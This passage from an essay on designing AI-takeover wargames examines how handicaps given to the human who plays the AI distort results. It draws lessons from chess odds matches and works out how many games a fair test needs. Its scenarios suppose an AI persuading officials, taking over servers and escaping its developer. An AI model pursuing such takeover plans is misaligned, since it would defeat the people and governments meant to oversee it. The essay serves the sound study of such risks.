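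If so, only the AI's effects need to be realistic. Ministers in a blackout wouldn't know how an AI had got into the power grid, so players in that role can react to an attack that the organisers simply declare successful just as they would to one worked out in detail. This is a good defence of exercises like RAND's, whose most useful finding was that players' plans depended on who they blamed.

The effects of an intrusion include everything the ministers would notice. A real intrusion might leave strange entries in a log for weeks before the lights went out, and someone might have reported them. If the facilitator grants the blackout without any such warning signs, the players respond to a more sudden event than they would face in reality.

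Players may also base their understanding of the situation on the game's rules. For example, a player acting as President might bomb a data centre because "the AI has already used its three actions this round". That decision accurately reflects the player's understanding of the rules, but a real president would have no such moment of safety.

### Players who learn the rule

People who play a game more than once get better at it, but they may not get better at handling the problem it represents. Goodman and colleagues describe a "last turn effect", in which players risk everything for a chance of victory at the end, even if this would leave them badly exposed in reality. An AI player in the final round has nothing to lose by attempting a takeover with a 5% chance of success, whereas a real AI would have a 95% chance of failing and facing the consequences.

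The facilitator could stop this by secretly changing the rules, but *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* argues that players need to know the rules before they decide, because undeclared changes can make results seem arbitrary and discourage players from trying. A rule that everyone knows can still leave the ending uncertain. For example, the facilitator could announce at the start that from round four onwards, a roll of 5 or 6 on a six-sided die ends the game after the round. The AI player then knows the odds but can't plan a last-minute gamble.

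Learning to beat a rule is a problem only if the rule doesn't represent AI accurately. If the AI needs new chips to run more copies, and the human players learn over several games to delay the deliveries, they have learned something a government could use. Learning to save their boldest requests for just before lunch, when the facilitator is always short of time, would teach them nothing about AI.

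### When a human win sets a lower bound

The sceptic is also right that extra actions taken by a person are still human actions. Someone who plays the AI with twenty actions a round has at most twenty human ideas. Defenders of these exercises can argue from the same point that if a human playing the AI can take over the game's world, a real AI that thinks better should manage at least as well. The human's win rate would then be a lower bound on the AI's.

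The argument works well for a specific plan. Suppose an AI player with no bonuses gets a company to hand over its servers by offering each of two rival executives the other's job. We can see that this company has a weakness without settling how clever a superintelligence is.

The AI player's success rate in a game is not a lower bound on a real AI's if a device gives the player more than a real AI would have. For example, the +3 persuasion bonus raises a reluctant minister's chance of agreeing from 5% to 20%, although the measured odds support less than 9%. If the AI needs any one of ten such ministers and each decides independently, it succeeds 89% of the time with the bonus and about 60% of the time at the measured odds.

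If a device makes persuasion too strong, understating another advantage, such as the number of copies the AI would have, doesn't reliably make up for it. A sensible AI player will notice that persuasion works unusually well and build the whole plan around it, so the result will depend mainly on the persuasion device.

The bound can also fail because the human players are weaker than the people they represent. Real ministers have departments, lawyers and several weeks, while the volunteers playing them have half an hour and may have met that morning, so an AI player's win over them doesn't show that a real AI would beat a government.

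A loss by the AI player is weak evidence of safety if the devices are modest, because a real AI might have found a plan that the player missed. Generous devices make a loss more informative, because if people can contain an AI that has more copies, money and information than a real one would, they could probably contain it with less. Even then, the result covers only the plans that the player thought of.

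In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe a wargame about two nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a cyberattack that could stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons, and the researchers deliberately made it more effective than a real one was likely to be. Earlier work had found that cyber operations rarely changed what people did. The researchers reasoned that if even this exaggerated attack made no difference, they could rule out a large role for weaker ones.

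The oversized attack did make a difference, so the effect of a realistic attack remains uncertain. A deliberately oversized device is most informative when it has no effect, because a realistic version would then be unlikely to have one either.

### Chess at odds

In chess, AI players really are stronger than humans, and people have measured the handicap needed to even out a game. Leela, an open-source chess program, has versions that specialise in starting without one of their pieces. On November 29, 2025, 19 players at a club in Jerusalem played against them for prize money. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while the program played at blitz pace, which usually gives each side only a few minutes for the whole game.

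Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the 31 games in which the program started without a rook. It won 18, drew eight and lost five against opponents ranging from club players to an International Master, the title below grandmaster.

The people who beat the program simplified the position until their extra material decided an endgame. They had to play very precisely. Nobody won with less than 97% accuracy by an online measure, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. The program won by keeping the board so chaotic that its opponents eventually overlooked something.

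A person playing the AI in a tabletop exercise is like a human playing chess against a program that starts without a rook. Each is weaker than the AI they have to match and gets an advantage to compensate. The tournament report estimates that an International Master rated about 2400 would score half the points against the rookless program in long games. A second copy of the program, also without a rook, would score half the points too, but it would do so by creating chaos on the board, whereas the master would do so by exchanging pieces.

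Someone who practised against the master to prepare for the copy would therefore prepare badly, because they would learn to avoid exchanges and then face an opponent that was willing to avoid them too. Similarly, extra actions can raise an AI player's win rate to whatever a designer thinks a superintelligence would achieve, but the human players may still learn the wrong defence.

The same program can play very differently depending on what its search assumes about the opponent. Most chess programs assume the opponent will find the best replies. When a program has given up its queen, nearly every line then looks lost, so the search gives little preference to moves that set traps. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes that assumption. After a set amount of search at each of the opponent's turns, the program stops updating its prediction of the reply. It then searches further ahead for its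 own best moves while still treating the opponent as fallible.

| Positions examined per move | Wins at queen odds, ordinary search | Wins, expecting a fallible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program won less often when it examined 20,000 positions than when it examined 800. Extra computing power helped only up to a point, because beyond that the program played more as if its opponent would make no mistakes. A designer who assumes that more compute always makes the AI player more dangerous to people is also assuming that the AI accounts for the mistakes people make.

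The setting changes the style of play as well as the results. Joshi had the program play itself from the normal starting position, with the same total computation each time. The ordinary version quickly exchanged pieces and drew most of its games. The version set to assume a much weaker opponent played games with trapped pieces, long-term sacrifices and checkmates in the middle of the board.

### Giving pieces and giving time

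Players can also use time as a handicap. In blitz chess, the rookless program performed at a rating of 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In the long games in Jerusalem, where it still moved quickly but the humans had time to think, it performed at 2321. According to Leela Chess Zero, the difference is about 600 Elo points.

The usual estimate for the gap between blitz and long games is about 500 points, so time seems to matter more when one side is trying to complicate the position. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of opponents differed greatly in strength. Still, it suggests a risk in setting each device separately and then using several at once. A small information advantage and a small speed advantage may combine to give an AI player a large one.

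People also misjudge how much a handicap helps, even in games they know very well. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by the grandmaster Kaufman, describes three matches between the chess program Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Nakamura drew a match of very fast games in which the program gave up its queen. At blitz, he lost 14–2 when it gave up a knight, then 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. He had expected getting a rook instead of a knight to help him more, although an upgrade to the program's hardware had worked against him. A facilitator guessing how many extra actions would make a game fair has far less experience to go on than Nakamura did.

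A handicap is also worth less against people who have practised with it. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the program gave up its queen in return for a knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games. At first the program scored over 86%, so they raised the time limit to three minutes plus one second per move.

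The program then played more than 400 games at that speed against masters and grandmasters. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and said that practising against the full queen-odds version had helped. Beating the program took over 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move gave players more than a minute on top of their three minutes.

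Players also found a loophole: a program that was still far behind would usually accept a draw by repeating moves. Draws didn't help anyone win the prize, but they would have made the humans look much stronger in a contest that only required not losing. An AI exercise can have the same loophole if the AI player has instructions to accept any truce while losing.

By December 2025, Leela's odds versions had played over a million games. The AI Futures Project has run its exercise a little over 30 times, and the runs can vary in ways that chess games can't.

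### One win for the humans and one for the AIs

The player who described the AI Futures game with competing factions had played the exercise once before. In the earlier game, the US government was much more competent and much more worried about AI than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the later game, China was the competent and worried government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

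The player attributed the difference to the two countries' bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause, China has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, because it would probably lose the race. China has much less to offer a United States that is ahead and isn't worried about a takeover. In the game, China couldn't persuade friendly countries like Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. It also had little time, since play began about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

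This is a plausible account of why the humans did better in one game, but it is about governments and doesn't show how much the AI player's devices mattered, because nobody set out to change only the devices. The worried government changed between games, and the other players and the facilitator's rulings may have changed too. In the later game, the AI's goals were drawn at random, and it got a desire for power within some ethical limits. A different draw could have produced an AI that helped China get its pause.

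The devices may also have had little chance to affect the result in games the humans won. A persuasion bonus and extra copies help an AI much less if a treaty stops its development before it gets them. If that happened, the AI player might have lost even with twice the advantages.

Chance alone could also explain the pattern. If the AI had an even chance of winning every game, whatever the scenario, each side would win one of two games half the time.

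To measure the effect of one device, organisers would have to run the same scenario repeatedly, with the same starting situation and the same goals for the AI. For example, they could let the AI player hear what everyone asks their AI advisers in half the games, and assign groups to the two versions at random. They would need enough games to tell a real effect from luck.

### Enough games to tell

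No published study seems to have done this with a person playing the AI, but a few have changed something similar. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) put stronger and weaker language models in the AI's role in a simulated wargame and found that the stronger ones did not win noticeably more often. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) ran a crisis wargame with 107 national security experts and varied the accuracy of an AI weapon and the training of its crew, which changed the quality of a tool that humans used. Tarraf and colleagues changed the rules between a baseline game and an AI game, but played only one of each.

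How many games would be enough depends on how large a difference the organisers want to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the AI's true win rates under the two settings, and *m* their average. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

games per setting = (1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the device has no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For win rates of 30% and 60%, *m* is 0.45. The numerator is about 3.77 and the denominator is 0.09, so each setting needs about 42 games.

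| AI's win rate rises from 30% to | Games needed per setting |
|---|---|
| 40% | 356 |
| 50% | 93 |
| 60% | 42 |
| 80% | 15 |

Confirming that a device doubled the AI's win rate would therefore take 84 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours. At that pace, 84 games would take about seven and a half years. If all 43 games had tested a single device, with half at each setting, they could have reliably detected an increase from a 30% win rate only if it rose to about 72% or higher.

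Counting past games would not be enough either. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and some groups had four players while others had as many as 60. The three facilitators also helped design the game, and they acknowledge pushing its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. If one of them had run most of the games at the higher setting, nobody could separate the facilitator's influence from the device's. A proper test would randomly assign both players and facilitators.

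Researchers could run more games by having language models play every role. Because models don't have to be scheduled, a researcher could run hundreds of games in the time it takes to organise one for people. The results would show how models respond to an AI with extra actions, but ministers may respond differently.

Epstein's test used scripts to keep every player's actions and dice rolls the same while changing the method of ruling on them. A designer could also use scripts to see which outcomes change when the AI gets +5 instead of +2. But scripted players can't respond to the AI's advantage, so this test, like the arithmetic, would leave out those responses.

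Schneider and colleagues' wargame offers a better model. They divided 580 players into 115 teams of four to six and randomly gave each team the cyberattack, a matching weakness in its own systems, both, or neither. All the teams faced the same first crisis, and all but 20 went on to a second, which was the same whatever they had done in the first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, and playing both took about three hours. There was no opponent and nobody ruled on the plans, so one team's luck or one umpire's opinion couldn't affect the results.

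Having the attack seems to have made teams bolder. In the second crisis, 21% of the teams that had the attack and no weakness used nuclear weapons, while no team without the attack did. The researchers concluded that overconfidence in an attack was more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable to one.

In the first crisis, 41% of the teams with only the attack put their nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28% of the teams that had neither. With fewer than 30 teams in each group on average, that gap could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 210 teams in each group, by the formula above.

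An organiser could adapt the design to AI by leaving out the AI player. Every team would read the same briefing about an AI that has escaped from its developer, except for one line. Half would read that the AI can copy itself to new servers within an hour, and half that it needs a month. The organiser would count how many teams in each group order an immediate shutdown. If the true shares were 60% and 30%, the study would need 84 teams, 31 fewer than Schneider and colleagues recruited.
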